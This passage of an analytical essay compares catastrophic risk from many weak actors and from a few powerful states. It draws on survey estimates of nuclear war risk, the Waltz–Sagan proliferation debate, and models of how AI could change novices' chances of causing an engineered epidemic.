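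Montague presents this as a reversal of the 2020 paper, which he reads as attributing most of the danger to weak actors. But Sandberg and Nelson say in their abstract that powerful actors are more likely to be responsible unless there are few steps, so Montague disagrees with them less than he suggests.

He bases his estimate of the step's difficulty on reasoning about ecosystems and product development, not on measurement. His argument also covers only new agents that could cause a global disaster. He accepts that known diseases are dangerous, but considers them less so because doctors and officials would know what they were facing. An outbreak much smaller than the ones he has in mind could still kill 10,000 people. Righetti's main estimates assume a known virus, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

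### Nine states with nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but few people think the risk of nuclear war is negligible. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters and collected earlier estimates of that risk. The table adds a recent estimate by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2026).

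| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 12 specialists, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | 0.11% to 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | 0.05% to 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | About 0.25% |
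| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | About 0.05% |
| David Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% |

The 2024 respondents estimated the chance over the whole period up to 2045 (5% for the median expert and 1% for the median superforecaster), which the table converts to a constant yearly rate. The higher estimates mostly concern less deadly events, which explains some of the disagreement. But the 2024 experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of five.

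Gross said his figure of a 2% chance of nuclear war each year is "not a rigorous estimate", according to MEAWW's *Nobel physicist links Iran war to rising nuclear threat*. He concludes that civilisation has a "half-life" of 34 years. His figure does give an even chance of nuclear war within about 34 years, but civilisation has that half-life only if every nuclear war would destroy it. Even his figure gives only about a 33% chance of nuclear war over 20 years, which is far too low for saturation.

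The 2024 experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.25% a year, somewhat higher than Righetti's central estimate of 0.15% for a deliberate epidemic without future AI. About 89,000 people able to cause such an epidemic contribute to that risk. If both estimates are roughly right, the nine governments with nuclear weapons create at least as much risk as a group nearly 10,000 times as large. The nuclear estimate also counts only events that kill at least 10 million people, while Righetti expects an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million.

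### Incentives that would move ordinary leaders

A few governments can pose more risk than many weak actors because their leaders may have reasons to attack that many people in their position would share. Bostrom calls the extreme case a *Type-2a vulnerability*, in which powerful actors have the technology to devastate civilisation and face incentives to use it. A Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, requires somebody with very unusual values.

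Bostrom's main example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces, particularly missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and hit back, so neither could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, warheads are easier to destroy and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then destroy the other and might survive almost unharmed. A leader who didn't want war could still start one for fear that the enemy was about to.

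If each of two leaders in such a crisis had an independent 10% chance of ordering a strike, the chance of war would be 19%. About 210,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, would create the same risk.

Williams and colleagues found some support for the view that actors' incentives matter more than their number. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it, even though neither event would increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

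But one survey result fits Bostrom's example poorly. When asked about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, the median respondent did not change their forecast. Perhaps they thought a navy able to find some submarines would still be far from able to destroy all of them at once.

Incentives can also improve without any state giving up its weapons. The median expert expected that a secure crisis communications network for leaders would cut the risk by 25%, and that a package of six policies would halve it. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, respondents thought it less important to remove the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. So they saw more benefit in helping leaders avoid a misunderstanding than in reducing the number of people who could order a strike alone.

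### Whether more nuclear states make war likelier

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about what happens when more states get nuclear weapons. Waltz argued in 1981 that their gradual spread could make the world more peaceful. He thought even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would make leaders cautious, including those who seemed reckless. If he was right, each state's attempt rate in the formula for total risk would fall as the number of nuclear states rose, and total risk could fall too.

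Sagan replied that the organisations that handle nuclear weapons do not always act in their country's interest. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it can build a bomb, new nuclear states may not protect their weapons well enough to deter an attack, and complex systems have accidents. On this view, each new nuclear state adds ways for a war to start, even if nobody wants one.

India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan saw evidence that the bomb had encouraged Pakistan's army to risk a conflict, while Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed limited. Both could be right, since nuclear weapons might make small wars more likely and large ones less likely.

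The experts in the 2024 survey were closer to Sagan, at least about Iran. The median expert gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 and thought an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 50%. That is more than we would expect from counting states or pairs of enemies, since a tenth nuclear state would increase the first by 11% and the second by 25%, so the risk evidently depends a great deal on which state gets the bomb. But a world in which Iran had built a bomb might also be more dangerous for other reasons, so the experts' answer doesn't isolate the effect of the weapon.

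Israel and the United States have since attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, which shows that efforts to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons can themselves lead to fighting. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) reports that the war in Ukraine has led some other states to reconsider getting nuclear weapons. Gross counts nine states that are considering it.

Waltz's case for optimism does not apply to lone actors. Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and expect the victim to identify them. An enemy can threaten a government's territory and population, but someone who plans to die in an attack may have nothing to lose.

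### The case against focusing on lone actors

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that people working on AI safety focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Hersman used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson helped to develop the 2020 model. They object that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but no such tests for chemical weapons or explosives, which require different skills.

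They are partly complaining about attacks too small to count as catastrophes. But they also worry that someone who asks an AI for help with a smaller attack today may be practising for a biological one, so a company that watches only for pandemics could miss an early warning. They want governments and companies to share more information, because companies lack classified intelligence about attackers and governments lack data on suspicious users.

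Cronin, the historian of dynamite, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. State-backed groups especially weaken the argument that ability and motive rarely go together, because a state can supply the ability to a group that already has the motive.

States have also used disease as a weapon on a larger scale than any terrorist has. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the 2017 paper whose estimates Thorstad reworked, notes that Japan caused a plague epidemic in China during the Second World War. It reports no evidence that a state has directly tried to make a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. But it warns that states might want one as a deterrent, especially if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.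 Such deterrents would create a Type-2a vulnerability, with disease in place of nuclear weapons.

Ngo (2024) points out in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the choice of attacker to worry about can reverse the policy someone favors. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases open models, and open models could help defenders. Someone who mainly fears states might therefore want more open models, while someone who mainly fears terrorists would want fewer. But an open model meant for defenders also reaches terrorists, so Ngo's argument for openness works only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

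### Why AI may still change most for novices

States may be more dangerous than novices today even if AI does little to increase the danger they pose. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would need AI to develop a new biological weapon when older ones would serve them well enough. He is just as sceptical about loners, who he thinks would probably botch the work and could more easily buy a rifle. But if he is right about states, AI adds little to their ability, and any large increase in capability has to come from actors other than states.

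The eight-step example shows how large that increase could be. The strong actor already succeeds 43% of the time, so even perfect help could only raise its chance by a factor of 2.3. The 10,000 weak actors together would match its expected number of successes if AI raised their chance at each step from 10% to about 28%. At 50%, they could expect 39 successes. These gains require AI to help with every step, so a single step like Montague's would prevent them.

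For this reason, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk of a biological catastrophe that kills a substantial share of humanity to poorly resourced actors. Its author thinks bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that AI could make biological weapons much more accessible. The author also thinks more than 80% of the risk from state programmes comes from accidental or unauthorised release, because a government is unlikely to release such a weapon on purpose.

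The author admits that these figures rest on "vibes and heuristics". The post also assumes, contrary to the motive argument, that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Its point about accidents is still useful. Deterring a government from using a disease doesn't stop the disease escaping from its laboratories, and the risk of escape grows with the number of places that handle it.

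### When numbers, power or incentives matter most

For weak and strong actors facing *n* equally difficult steps, the comparison comes down to one equation:

Weak successes ÷ strong successes = (ratio of numbers) × (ratio of attempt rates) × (ratio of chances per step)ⁿ

Each ratio is the weak actors' figure divided by the strong actors' figure. The number of weak actors matters most when *n* is small or when AI gives them a fair chance of succeeding at every step, provided that some of them also have the motive. Much ordinary hacking now meets these conditions.

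An actor's power matters most when causing a catastrophe takes many steps, or one step that only a rich organisation can complete. For a terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb, getting fissile material is such a step.

Incentives matter most when few actors can cause a catastrophe but they could come to see an attack as the sensible choice. This is the main danger with the nuclear weapons that states already have. A crisis between two of those states could raise the risk more than several years of peaceful relations with a new nuclear state.

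It is less clear whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones pose the greater risk of engineered epidemics. If an epidemic requires a new agent and Montague is right about how hard it is to make one spread, organised groups and states will remain the main danger however many people AI teaches. If a known virus is enough and AI can help with all the remaining steps, the number of novices will matter more. The known virus is the more relevant case at a threshold of 10,000 deaths, because an outbreak can kill that many people without being global or involving a new agent.
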